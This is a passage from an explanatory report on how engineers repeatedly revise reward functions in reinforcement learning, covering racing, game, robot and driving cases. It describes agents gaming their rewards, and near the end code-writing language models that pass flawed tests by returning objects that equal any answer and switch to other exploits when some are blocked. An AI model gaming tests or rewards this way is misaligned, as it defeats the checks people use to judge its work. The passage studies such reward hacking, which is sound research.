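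GT Sophy received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe in the October rematch, as many as in the whole July event. The counts are very small, but they give no sign that it won the rematch because its etiquette had improved.

The choice of training opponents alone could also produce both kinds of bad driving. The team trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups of opponents and raced them against the October agent. Agents trained only against the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were uncompetitive. Agents trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved earlier agents did best on both collisions and competitiveness. An engineer who saw only the finished agents could easily have blamed the collision penalty for either failure.

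The October agent's performance still depended on its reward. In another set of tests, removing the passing term lowered the agent's average team score from 19.7 to 14.9, while removing special practice in slipstreaming (driving close behind a car to reduce air resistance) lowered it to 18.6. However, neither account lists the passing term among the changes made after July.

### Who judged sportsmanship, and when the team stopped

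The team had no formula for sportsmanship, so people made the final judgement. During training, the team saved thousands of policies and filtered them automatically by lap time, collisions and departures from the track. It put the remaining policies through a set of driving tests, and a committee examined the scores, plots and videos to pick a few that seemed competitive and well behaved. These policies raced one another, and the committee chose finalists. Polyphony's test drivers then raced against the finalists and reported their impressions.

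Wurman and colleagues found that after overall performance had stopped improving, successive policies from the same run kept changing slightly, with one better at passing and the next better at a chicane. Training alone therefore could not determine which policy to choose. The committee's selection could remove some bad behaviour without another reward revision, so the cars in the October race reflect the committee's choices as well as the reward function.

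For the start at Sarthe, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a chicane, the team tried many variations of the reward to find an agent that the test drivers considered acceptable and that did not lose too many places. These two criteria are the closest the published accounts come to a stopping rule. In October, the cars used the resulting policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, though it recovered to win.

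The team reports no criterion for deciding when the rest of the reward was finished. The July revision had to end because the race was a week away, and the October agents were the best the committee and test drivers could find by the rematch. Sony kept working on GT Sophy as it turned the agent into a commercial opponent for Gran Turismo 7, and researchers have since used language models to write rewards for the game.

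### Pokémon Red and the cost of penalties

Penalties can fail more simply than GT Sophy's did, by being so large that the agent stops learning. Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores towns and countryside and battles with captured creatures. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents on the game's opening tasks: leaving the house, reaching tall grass and winning a first battle. Their early agents received small rewards for moving, and some learned to pace between two tiles. Others pressed the same button repeatedly or did nothing.

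The researchers first added large penalties for the useless button presses. Returns became strongly negative and training grew unstable. They then cut the penalties by about a factor of ten, to between 0.02 and 0.2 points, and made them rise gradually. For example, three identical presses in a row drew a penalty of 0.1 points, and more than five added another 0.2. Other penalties applied to revisiting a tile too often and to repeating a pattern of actions. The researchers also removed the Start and Select buttons, which changed the agent's possible actions but not its reward.

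In samples of 1,000 episodes, the share that met Mudireddy and Patibandla's definition of a loop fell from 41.2% without the anti-loop penalties to 4.7% with them. An episode counted as a loop if the agent visited one tile more than ten times or triggered the pattern detector more than 20 times. The new reward penalised repeated visits and the same patterns, so the drop shows only that the agent learned to avoid the penalties. The final agents left the house in about 65% of episodes and won roughly half their battles, but the paper gives no earlier rates for comparison.

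They also left a reward for movement in place. Pacing between two tiles still earns at least 0.2 points per step, so pacing loses points only when several penalties apply at once. Rewarding only the first visit to each tile would have removed the incentive to pace, just as rewarding each target only once would remove the incentive to circle in the boat race.

Removing a reward can also cause problems, however. *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025) compared agents with and without a reward for restoring their creatures' health. These were parallel experiments, not successive revisions, but they test the obvious repair of removing the reward. With the reward, agents that started with the creature Bulbasaur learned to prolong battles in a cave by draining health from an enemy that drained it back. They healed about 400 times on average and never reached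 Cerulean City, a later goal. Without the reward, 26% of the Bulbasaur agents reached it.

Agents that started with Squirtle, a different creature, mostly did not use this exploit, and 85% of them reached the city with the healing reward in place. Removing the reward raised that figure to 91%, but the agents almost stopped visiting the game's healing centres, and the share that beat the city's gym leader fell from 27% to 7%. These last two figures are rough because results varied a lot between runs. The healing reward was therefore apparently useful with Squirtle, although it had been a serious flaw with the other starting creature. Pleines and colleagues warn that refining the reward further risks new exploits and side effects.

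### Slay the Spire 2 and the stalled fights

A developer's project page, *Reward Shaping* (2026), describes three reward functions for an agent that fights battles in Slay the Spire 2, a card game. Each turn, the agent plays cards from its hand and then ends the turn, after which the enemy attacks. The first reward gave 1 point for winning a fight and −1 for losing. A fight took 20 to 30 actions, and the untrained agent lost about 98% of the time. After thousands of episodes, it still played almost at random.

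The developer then rewarded the agent for killing enemies and penalised it for losing health. The win rate rose to between 40% and 50%, but fights that should have taken five or six turns began to last more than 40. The agent played useless cards to put off ending its turn, and harmful effects built up until it lost. The developer noticed the problem in the graph of episode length, since the win rate had seemed plausible.

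According to the developer, the agent was minimising the health it lost per step instead of per fight. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the return adds up losses over the fight, and spreading the same damage over more steps leaves the sum unchanged. Discounting probably gave the agent an incentive to delay damage, since later damage counts for less.

The third reward subtracted twice the fraction of health the agent lost, plus 0.01 points for each turn. It gave −1 for a defeat and between 1 and 2 for a victory, depending on the health remaining. Fights shortened to between four and eight turns, and the win rate rose to 70–85% on the first stage of the game used in training. The developer credits the turn penalty with ending the stalling, but the penalty was small. It reduced the reward for a 40-turn fight by only 0.34 points more than for a six-turn one. Losing 11% of its health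 in a fight it won lowered the agent's reward by about the same amount, through both the damage penalty and the smaller reward for victory. The developer restored the reward for winning at the same time as adding the turn penalty, and that change may have mattered more.

The first reward was too sparse to learn from, the second led to an exploit, and the developer reports no exploit of the third. The page's title therefore overstates the case by saying that the agent gamed every version. The developer stopped training each version after an hour or two, so the two revisions took less than a day of computing, while a single revision of GT Sophy's reward took at least a week to train.

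## Successive reward revisions on real and simulated robots

Engineers usually train a robot's policy in a simulator and then run it on the real robot. A policy that succeeds in simulation can still overheat a motor, wear out a joint or fall over, so a team may discover only after training seems finished that the reward needs another revision. One of the fullest published records is of Cassie, a two-legged robot about a metre tall and weighing 31 kg. Xie, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Iterative Reinforcement Learning Based Design of Dynamic Locomotion Skills for Cassie*, describe several successive rewards and the policies they tested on the robot. In the conference version, *Learning Locomotion Skills for Cassie* (2020), they object that researchers commonly describe reinforcement learning as a one-shot process with a well-defined reward, when designers often need several versions.

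### Cassie's shaking pelvis

The first version of the reward function rewarded the agent for imitating a reference motion. The team recorded stepping and walking from an existing hand-tuned controller and rescaled the walk for other speeds. They trained four policies this way, one each for stepping in place, walking forward at up to 0.8 metres per second, walking forward faster than that, and walking backward.

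The stepping policy worked on the robot, but the pelvis shook, as it had in simulation. The shaking did not stop the simulated robot from doing its task, but on the real one it caused excessive wear. The team therefore wrote a new reward with no imitation term:

r = 0.5 exp(−‖ω‖²) + 0.5 r_rp

Here ω is the angular velocity of the pelvis, so the first term is largest when the pelvis does not rotate. The second term, r_rp, rewards the robot for keeping to the commanded speed.

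The team first tried fine-tuning the existing policy, which means they continued training it on the new reward. They set the commanded speed to zero, and the robot learned to stand still.

Under this formula, a motionless robot gets the maximum on both terms when the commanded speed is zero, because it matches the command and has ω = 0. A robot that steps in place rotates its pelvis a little as it shifts its weight from foot to foot. If the pelvis rotates at 0.3 radians per second, for example, exp(−0.09) is about 0.91, which lowers the reward by about 0.04 points at each time step. The imitation reward had encouraged the robot to lift its feet, but the team had removed it, and no term in the new reward does the same.

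A designer could instead keep the imitation terms and add the pelvis term to them. Xie and colleagues argue that repeatedly adding terms makes reward functions more and more cumbersome and can still change the behaviour in unexpected ways, but the practice is common. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), engineers training a four-legged robot added a large joint-limit penalty because earlier policies had briefly hit the limits. They also added penalties for thigh and calf contact, which stopped the calves scraping the ground when the robot walked backward. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms. The researchers got two humanoid robots walking with a much shorter list and found it easier to tune.

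### Using the old policy as a constraint

The remedy on Cassie was to store examples of the old policy's behaviour and penalise the new policy for departing from them. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the old policy in simulation with random noise added to its actions. At each state, store the state and the action the policy would have taken without the noise.
2. Start a fresh neural network, and write a reward that covers only the new fault.
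3. At each update, let the new policy act for 3,000 steps and calculate which change to the network would raise the new reward.
4. Compare the new policy's actions with the stored ones at 3,000 stored states, and calculate which change would bring them closer. Apply both changes together, with a weight w on the second.

Training therefore maximises

J(θ) − w · E[(m_θ(s) − m_old(s))²],

where J(θ) is the expected return under the new reward, m_θ(s) is the new policy's noise-free action in state s, and m_old(s) is the stored action. The team calls the stored pairs DASS samples, for "deterministic action, stochastic state".

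The noise in the first step matters a great deal because walking is a repeating cycle. A policy that runs without noise hardly ever leaves that cycle, so its samples contain no examples of recovering from a disturbance. Xie and colleagues checked this by training small networks to copy the original stepping policy, which had a return of about 394.5 over 400 control steps. A copy trained on 600 samples gathered with noise reached 394.2, while copies trained on samples gathered without noise averaged 66.2.

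Standing still no longer benefits the new policy, because the stored samples come from a robot that is stepping. In some of these states the old policy lifts a leg, and a policy that kept the leg down would have to choose very different actions. Because the difference is squared, large departures are penalized disproportionately. If steadying the pelvis takes corrections of 0.05 radians and suppressing a step takes 0.5 (invented figures), suppressing the step incurs 100 times the penalty. The new policy can therefore make many small corrections with little penalty, but it would incur a large one by abandoning the gait.

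With the same pelvis reward plus the samples, the robot kept stepping in place and its pelvis moved much more smoothly, in simulation and on hardware. The team then applied the method to forward walking, with 3,000 samples at each of ten speeds, and combined the result with backward and fast forward walking in a single network. That policy reached 1.14 metres per second on a treadmill. *Learning Locomotion Skills for Cassie* reports a top speed of 1.24 metres per second, 20% faster than other gaits reported for the robot.

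### Softer and higher steps

The walking policies still moved noisily, so the team wrote a reward that only discouraged joint acceleration. On its own, that reward would favour a robot that never moved, but the samples preserved the gait. The new policy moved the joints more smoothly, and the real robot's feet met the ground more softly and quietly. Earlier policies had lifted the feet at most 10 cm. Another reward penalised lifting a foot less than 20 cm, and the robot learned to lift its feet up to that height. When the team put boards in its path, it stepped on them and recovered within several steps.

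Each of these rewards could be short because it did not need terms for behavior that earlier rewards had already trained. In Gran Turismo, by contrast, Sony AI kept all its objectives in one weighted sum, so changing one penalty could upset its balance with the others.

However, the samples record everything the old policy did, including faults nobody has noticed yet, and the penalty preserves those too. The penalty compares actions, not their consequences, so a harmless change incurs the same penalty as a harmful one of equal size. The designer also has to choose w. If w is too low, the robot can go back to standing still, and if it is too high, the new reward has little effect.

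The squared penalty is tiny for small departures, and each round samples from a recent policy rather than the original one, so small losses could add up over many rounds. Xie and colleagues publish a comparison of the pelvis's rotation before and after the pelvis round, but no such comparison for the later rounds. They do write that the high-stepping policy kept walking well.

The remaining fault was that the real robot's steps were more uneven in length than in simulation, and the team could not identify the cause. Changing the reward again would have helped little, because training took place in a simulator where the fault hardly appeared.

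*SHOES* (2026) trains a four-legged robot in two stages, the first of which uses shaping rewards for things like gait and foot clearance. When the researchers kept those rewards in the second stage, the policy collapsed into standing still or walking very cautiously. They then set all the shaping rewards to zero and relied on the first network, which they had frozen, to preserve the gait. Cassie had stood still for the opposite reason, because its team had removed the old reward terms. In both cases, the working solution was to use the old policy, rather than the old reward terms, to maintain the old objectives.

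Later progress on Cassie came from more than better rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) had Cassie run 400 metres in 2 minutes 34 seconds and jump 1.4 metres forward, with no tuning on the physical robot. They attribute much of its ability to a network that takes in both a short and a long history of the robot's movements, and to training on a wide range of tasks.

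### Exploits and refinements

Standing still was an exploit, since the robot earned a high reward without stepping as the team wanted. The softer and higher steps were refinements of style, because Cassie already walked as intended and the designers wanted it to walk differently. Correcting the shaking pelvis is closer to a refinement, because the robot was already stepping in place as the team had asked, although the shaking caused a practical problem.

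Designers should respond differently to a failed refinement and an exploit. After a failed refinement, the designer can return to the previous policy, which still does the task. An exploit means that the reward favors something other than the task, so the designer has to find out what it favors before changing any reward weights. Counting both as "reward revisions" can make a project that mostly refined a working gait look as if it kept having to fix exploits.

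### Stacking blocks

Exploits were a larger part of the work in a block-stacking project at DeepMind. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The agent learned nothing when rewarded only for a finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. The researchers then compared three rewards that also gave credit for intermediate stages, training ten agents on each.

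| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for a finished stack | No learning |
| Also 0.25 for lifting the brick at least 3 cm | Slowly learned to grasp |
| Also 0.125 for having the fingers near the brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but not to stack |
| Also smoothly increasing rewards for approaching the brick and then the stacking position | Learned to stack |

These comparisons are parallel and do not show the order in which the team wrote the rewards. But Popov and colleagues mention three failures that occurred while they were designing the components. Some agents learned a grip unsuitable for stacking. Others held on to the brick because letting go ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. One version of the reward led agents to flip the brick, as Krakovna and colleagues describe, because it measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

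The flip became one of the best-known exploits in the field. According to the published reward table, a brick can be 3 cm above the table only if the arm is holding it. Whether this is true depends on which point of the brick the program measures. Moving the reference point away from the bottom face would remove this exploit, though a brick held high in the air would still not be stacked.

The agents that kept holding the brick may not have been exploiting the reward. The final reward function gave points at every time step. With 100 steps left, holding the brick would earn 25 points, or at most 50 if the arm held it at the stacking position. If releasing it meant five steps without reward, the finished stack would then earn 95. Stacking is clearly better, but an agent that has never completed a stack has only experienced the loss from letting go. If the faulty version had similar values,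 its agents were stuck at a poor solution without having found the best one. A designer who mistook this for an exploit might have lowered the grasping reward and made the task harder to learn.

Alex Irpan, who then worked in robotics, discusses the project in the essay *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018). Irpan thinks such poor local solutions are much more common than exploits, and guesses from the number of terms and coefficients in the stacking reward that it took "a lot" of time to design.

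Popov and colleagues also found they could avoid most of that work by changing where episodes began. When they started some episodes with the brick already in the gripper, a few agents learned to stack with only the grasping and stacking rewards. All ten agents learned from the stacking reward alone, within a million time steps, when episodes started at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task. The second method needs a person or an existing policy to demonstrate the task, so it helps least on a task that nobody has solved yet.

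### The hammer and the nail

Irpan also tells a story that people often repeat as an example of endless reward repair. In a talk, a researcher described a simulated robot hand that had to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The first reward measured how far the nail had gone in, and the robot punched the nail in with its own limbs. After the researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer and trained the robot again, it picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail.

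Irpan acknowledges that the story is second-hand, had seen no video of the behaviour, and gives neither the researcher's name nor the formula. Irpan finds it plausible, and it resembles documented cases. The added term rewarded a step toward the goal, as the targets did in CoastRunners, and did not require the robot to keep hold of the hammer while striking. But the story includes only one revision and no account of what followed, so it cannot show that further repairs would also have failed. Whether punching the nail was a failure depends on an unstated requirement, since it would probably damage a real hand but not a simulated one.

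### Faults that appeared on hardware

In Disney's robot version of Olaf, the snowman from *Frozen*, a fault found on the machine led to a reward term. Olaf has a heavy head on a slim neck with room only for small motors, which frequently overheated in early experiments. The simulator that Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) used in *Olaf* did not model temperature, so they could not simply penalise heat. They recorded 20 minutes of data from the robot, fitted a model of how the motors warm up and cool down, added it to the simulator, and gave the policy the temperatures as an input.

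The new term penalised the policy whenever it broke the condition

dT/dt ≤ 0.312 × (80 − T),

where T is the motor's temperature in degrees Celsius. At 70 °C, this permits heating of about 3 degrees per second. At 80 °C, it permits none, and above that the motor has to cool. A simple penalty for exceeding 80 °C would have arrived too late for the policy to connect it with the effort that had caused it.

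The team then tested policies with and without the term on the robot, with Olaf looking upward and turning his head. Without the term, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect it. With the term, the robot repeated the motion for an hour and the motor settled at about 77 °C. Near the limit, the policy let the head sink towards the horizontal, so Olaf followed the animation less closely. Müller and colleagues also added a penalty for sudden changes in the vertical speed of the feet, which made the footsteps 13.5 decibels quieter on average. This is stronger evidence than most reward histories contain, because the team measured the effect of each term on the real robot.

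*From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) gives an even more detailed log, covering eleven versions of a project to train a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform Awa Odori, a Japanese festival dance. The reward measured how closely the robot matched a reference motion taken from a video. Its formula stayed the same, but edits to the reference changed which movements earned reward, so several of the versions were in effect reward revisions.

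| Version | Main change | Success in simulation | Result on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dance as captured | 98.3% | Fell after roughly ten seconds |
| 2 | Corrected the random variation in simulated physics | 98.5% | Finished on a foam mat, steadied by hand |
| 3 | Added lasting errors to the robot's estimates of its position and speed | 97.6% | Danced unaided for 22 seconds on a hard floor |
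| 4 | Made some movements smaller | 99.6% | Finished, visibly unstable |
| 5 | Made movements smaller and kept the dance in place | 99.7% | Finished all 43 seconds three times, then fell at the abrupt ending |
| 6 | Added an ending in which the robot stands still | 99.7% | Finished and switched safely to its walking controller |

A simulated run counted as a success if it lasted ten seconds without a large error, so the success rate was a poor predictor of performance in a 43-second dance. Version 3 had the lowest success rate but was the first to dance unaided on the robot. It also earned less reward than version 2, about 35 points against 40, because Shehata had deliberately made its position estimates unreliable. Those estimates drift on a real robot, and earlier policies had relied on them and stepped sideways after an error. Later versions extended the dance to 9.7 minutes.

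The hardware evidence is limited. Shehata recorded only a few trials of each version and did not keep the floor, operator or session the same, so the log can show that the robot went from falling to finishing but not how much each change contributed. Shehata also did not strictly follow the rule of one change per version. Versions 4 and 5 altered the dance and also dropped the position errors introduced in version 3, which Shehata had removed to export the policy and did not switch back on.

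This undid an earlier repair. Later versions started from version 3's network, but in simulation they again followed the estimated position closely, with an error of about 0.1 metres compared with 0.53 in version 3. In October 2026, the robot ended its long routine about 1.5 metres behind where it had started. Shehata thinks the policy was following a drifting estimate, and proposes restoring the errors as the first thing to try. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier, so the robot's calibration may also have contributed. Starting from the old network did not preserve what it had learned, as had also happened in the first attempt on Cassie.

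### When the reward is the wrong thing to revise

Shehata's project had another fault that a designer could easily have blamed on the reward. Some policies that did very well in simulation trembled and fell on the robot. The file used to transfer the policy also contained robot settings, and the training software had written some of them incorrectly without warning. Repairing the file took seconds and required no retraining.

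*AGILE* (2026), a guide to training humanoids, recommends correcting the simulator rather than compensating with reward shaping when the real robot behaves very differently from the simulated one. In an early experiment in *The Open Ant* (2026), for example, the simulated robot earned high rewards by rapidly jittering its feet, which the real robot could not reproduce. A penalty for jitter might have suppressed this behavior, but the simulator would still have modeled foot movement incorrectly.

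*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a case in which no reward could have worked. To get a simulated humanoid to lift one leg, Bora rewarded it for following a hand-written reference motion. Seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration each improved the quantity they targeted, but the robot never balanced on one leg. In the reference pose, its centre of mass was 21 cm to the side of the supporting foot, so a robot that copied the pose would fall over. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees reduced the gap to 2 cm. The repaired motion kept the raised foot off the ground throughout when played back without learned corrections.

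Two other faults in the same project did come from the reward. The robot crept forward when its commanded speed was zero. Its reward for matching the command was exp(−v²/0.25), where v is the unwanted speed in metres per second. This function is almost flat near zero, so creeping at 0.05 metres per second loses only 0.01 points. If moving slightly makes balancing easier and earns 0.4v points (an invented figure), creeping at that speed earns 0.02 points, which is more than it loses. Bora added a penalty of 1.5v that applied only when the commanded speed was zero. Unlike the squared term, it takes effect from the smallest movement, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. Cassie's pelvis term is also almost flat near its maximum, so it too does little to discourage small movements.

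The second fault began when Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist, following settings written for a robot that turns with its hips. The waist moved to its 45-degree limit and stayed there. The training statistics did not reveal the fault, since the twisted robot earned more reward than the corrected one (27.4 against 25.7) and fell in fewer episodes (2.8% against 5.3%). *AGILE* advises engineers to compare the reward with measures of the task, because a reward that rises without progress on the task suggests an exploit. Here, using falls as the measure would have missed the fault. Bora's final version gave the waist a target angle and rewarded the robot for matching it. All these results come from one training run in simulation.

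*PhySA* (2026) reports a simpler failure, in which the reward was overfitted to one robot's body. The reward gave a bonus for staying upright, defined as keeping the body at least 1.1 metres high, a threshold suited to a standard simulated humanoid. When the researchers reused the reward on a model of the G1, which stands only 0.79 metres high, the robot could never earn the bonus and lost 10 points at every step however well it stood. Scaling the threshold to the robot's height took one line of code, but even the best settings they tried did not reproduce the improvement they had found with the original humanoid.

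Sometimes the practical solution is to restrict what the robot can do. In *Walking, Rolling, and Beyond* (2025), researchers wanted a robot inspired by TARS, the slab-shaped machine in *Interstellar*, to roll like a wheel. The simulated robot hopped like a frog when the reward for heading towards the goal dominated, and rocked in place when the reward for spinning did. Changing the rewards alone never produced proper rolling. The robot rolled once the researchers locked its outer joints at 90 degrees, which gave it the shape of a rimless wheel, and rewarded it for spinning.

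## How many rounds the loops took and why they stopped

In this comparison, a round is a change to the reward function, together with the training and inspection that follow. Changes to the network, the training opponents or the simulator do not count, nor does longer training under the same reward, even if it brings out a new exploit. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on reward hacking (another name for exploiting a reward), makes a similar distinction. It uses "co-adaptation" for cases where people repair the evaluation and later training responds to the repair, and treats a policy that adapts to a fixed evaluation as a separate case.

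Some rounds repair an exploit, while others only tune the reward to change how quickly the agent learns or how it carries out the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* describes a test that helps tell them apart. The designer estimates the return of the bad behaviour, then the return of the same behaviour changed as little as possible to remove the fault. If the faulty version earns more, the reward probably has a loophole, and a repair has to make the corrected version earn more.

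Changing a single weight may or may not repair an exploit. In the invented boat race, finishing earned 700 points and circling earned 1,500, without discounting. Raising the finishing bonus from 500 to 600 points still leaves circling more rewarding, but raising it to 1,400 repairs the exploit because finishing then earns 1,600.

Few projects publish enough numbers for this test, so the table below counts both kinds of round. It gives the smallest number of rounds consistent with each account. If a team tried several versions in succession without saying how many, those versions count as two rounds. Experiments run in parallel don't count. An edit to a reference motion counts if the reward measures how closely the robot follows that motion.

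| Case | Minimum rounds | Last known fault | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners | 0 | Circling in the lagoon | Not recorded |
| GT Sophy, collision penalties | 3 | Two penalties for contact in the last race | Race date |
| Pokémon Red, opening tasks | 2 | Loops in 4.7% of episodes | Not recorded |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 2 | Stalled fights (repaired) | Not recorded |
| Hungry Thirsty, 30 people | About 3 on average | 16 of 30 rewards did not encode the task | End of the hour |
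| Cassie | 3 | Uneven steps on the real robot | Fault tolerated |
| Block stacking | 1 | Flipped or unreleased brick (repaired) | Not recorded |
| Hammer and nail | 1 | Hammer thrown at the nail | Not recorded |
| Olaf | 1 | Head sinks when the neck motor is hot | Heat test passed, sinking tolerated |
| Awa Odori dance | 3 | Robot drifts about 1.5 metres | Still open, with a repair proposed |
| Bora's humanoid | 3 | Slow creep when told to stand still | Not recorded |

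Excluding Hungry Thirsty, where participants tried 4.1 rewards on average, the ten projects total 19 rounds, and none has more than three. These figures are probably far too low. The three rounds for GT Sophy cover only the collision penalties, while Sony AI attributes the whole reward to "years of iterative design". The count also excludes repairs made outside the reward function, such as the stored examples that kept Cassie stepping.

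### How the loops ended

Six of the eleven rows give no reason for stopping. The rest ended in four ways, and some projects fit more than one.

The best evidence comes from tests that do not use the training reward, such as Olaf's heat test and the test drivers' races against GT Sophy. But these tests examined policies, and one reward can produce both good and bad policies. Sony AI's committee chose a few policies from thousands, so its approval does not show that the reward reliably led to good driving.

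Xie and colleagues kept each new policy for Cassie close to one that already worked. This made the loop manageable, but it shows little about whether the rewards were right, because the pelvis reward alone still favoured standing in place.

Some loops stopped because of a deadline or a budget, which doesn't show that the reward was free of faults. The Hungry Thirsty task had a one-hour limit, and Eureka stops after a fixed number of search iterations whether or not a fault remains. GT Sophy's July revision ended because the race was a week away. Michael Spranger of Sony AI told Digital Trends that the agent had been too aggressive in testing and then lost that race because it was too timid.

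Some teams stopped without fixing a fault they knew about. Xie and colleagues never found out why Cassie's steps were uneven on the real robot, but they observed that it walked robustly anyway. Olaf's designers accepted a sinking head to keep a motor from overheating. Both decisions seem sensible, but they show that the robot was good enough for its purpose, which is a lower standard than a correct reward.

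None of these endings shows that the reward was right, in the sense that its best policy does the task as well as possible. Only Hungry Thirsty was small enough for researchers to check this directly. Booth and colleagues found a valid final reward in 14 sessions, but these ended for the same reason as the other 16, so the reason a session ended did not indicate whether its reward was valid.

Finished rewards for autonomous driving give a further warning. Besides finding that most of nine published rewards ranked a crash above a parked car, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* calculated how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. If p is the proportion of trips that succeed, the break-even point is where

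p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash) = G(parked),

with G standing for the return of each outcome. In the earlier driving example these returns were 10, −50 and 0, which makes p five-sixths. The car then completes five trips for every crash. Since the survey assumes that a crash happens halfway through a trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash, or 55 kilometres if each trip is 10 kilometres long.

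Under even the strictest of the nine published rewards, a policy would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the survey's rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Real-world safety standards apply to eight of the rewards, but not to the ninth, which came from work on a racing video game.

A realistic crash penalty can teach a clumsy agent never to move. The survey acknowledges this and suggests writing the realistic penalty into the task definition, then training with a small penalty that rises to the full value as the agent improves. As with GT Sophy, how large a penalty an agent can handle depends on how well it drives, so a weight that suits the current agent may be too lenient for a better one.

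### Why the record is thin

The driving survey is also the best evidence on what researchers leave out of their papers. It covered 19 publications and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The missing details for the other nine came from correspondence with the researchers.

All eight teams that explained how they had designed their rewards had used trial and error. They began with a weighted sum, then adjusted the weights or changed the terms, and stopped when the algorithm learned a policy that satisfied them. Readers can't tell from the final formula alone how many attempts came before it or what the team would have found unsatisfactory.

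Readers also can't easily infer the number of rounds from the reward formula. Eight of the ten papers used reward shaping, but only two of them acknowledged it, and none explicitly separated the shaping terms from those that defined the task. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, could have been part of the original aim or a patch added in a later round because the agent swerved.

Designers also fix faults before publication. The survey found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers and suggests that trial and error had probably caught them. A designer who saw a car driving in circles would have changed the reward and published the later version. The absence of such loopholes from the published papers is therefore weak evidence that they were rare during development.

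Publishing only the projects that succeeded lowers the reported count further. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each round has a 20% chance of producing an acceptable agent and that every team gives up after five failed rounds. About 67% of teams succeed, after an average of 2.6 rounds, and the rest publish nothing. If nobody gave up, the average would be five rounds. Someone who reads only the published papers therefore sees a 100% success rate and about half the average number of rounds needed without the limit.

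Reports are also biased toward failures, because a striking exploit makes a good story. People retell the CoastRunners and hammer cases for their failures, and neither account includes a successful repair. Since many reports of successes also leave out the failed rounds, an average of the numbers in the table would mostly reflect what people chose to write down.

Better records would take little extra work. A team could keep each reward with its discount factor and training settings, note the behaviour that led to the next change, and state why it stopped revising. Shehata's log of the Awa Odori project comes close to this, so readers can see that a later version undid an earlier repair.

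### Whether an ending lasts

A loop can reopen because people want something new. Sony AI trained version 2.1 of GT Sophy, released for Gran Turismo 7 in March 2025, to show more sportsmanship than before. According to the driving survey, revising a reward is appropriate when watching an agent changes the designer's understanding of the task, provided the new reward reflects only that new understanding.

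A loop can also reopen when the task stays the same but the agent gets stronger. This may happen almost immediately. According to the survey, designers probably tend to train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to compare rewards, so the final run may find exploits that the shorter runs missed.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) systematically tested the effect of stronger agents in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars in traffic, setting social distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each flawed reward, they defined a true reward, which they used to judge the agents but not to train them. They then varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

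Larger networks earned less true reward with five of the nine rewards. With four of those five, true reward fell suddenly as behaviour changed, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition.

One traffic task shows how a designer could miss the problem. An automated car had to join a highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short commutes, but the flawed reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it left the passengers in the stopped car stuck. A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen the car merge and had no reason to revise the reward.

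Other kinds of agent strength mattered besides network size. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration also lowered the true reward. Checking for a positive correlation between the proxy and true rewards would not have reliably warned of exploits, since most of the cases where exploits appeared had one.

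Two of the five failures depend heavily on how the researchers defined the true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. The true reward fell because it measured cost, at $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit. Many patients would prefer the larger network's treatment. In the epidemic task, the true reward included the political cost of early restrictions, which the flawed reward ignored. The traffic failures are more convincing because hardly anyone would accept the outcome for passengers on the ramp.

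With the other four rewards, larger networks caused no such fall. In one version of Riverraid, agents with larger networks flew better and scored more points. Pan and colleagues chose flawed rewards on purpose and did not revise them, so their experiments show that a stronger agent can make another redesign necessary, but not how often this happens in practice.

### What newer agents changed

The 2022 networks were tiny by current standards. Much of the later evidence comes from language models that write code, where the reward is often the share of automated tests the code passes. These results partly confirm and partly qualify the earlier finding.

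The closest confirmation concerns longer training and comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained models on programming problems and left three ways to fool the tests, including returning an object that the computer treats as equal to any correct answer. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the share of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed almost all of a complete set of tests rose to about 65% late in training.

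During the same run, the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% around training step 100, then fell to 12%. The pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 86%. An engineer who checked the model at step 100 could have judged the reward good enough, then made the model much worse by training it further.

Beigi and colleagues also changed the tests, which is close to a round of reward repair. When they blocked some of the exploits, the models switched to the ones that still worked. When they used the complete tests as the reward, exploitation subsided, but it quickly returned after they restored the flawed tests. A repair that stops one exploit may therefore leave the model ready to use another.

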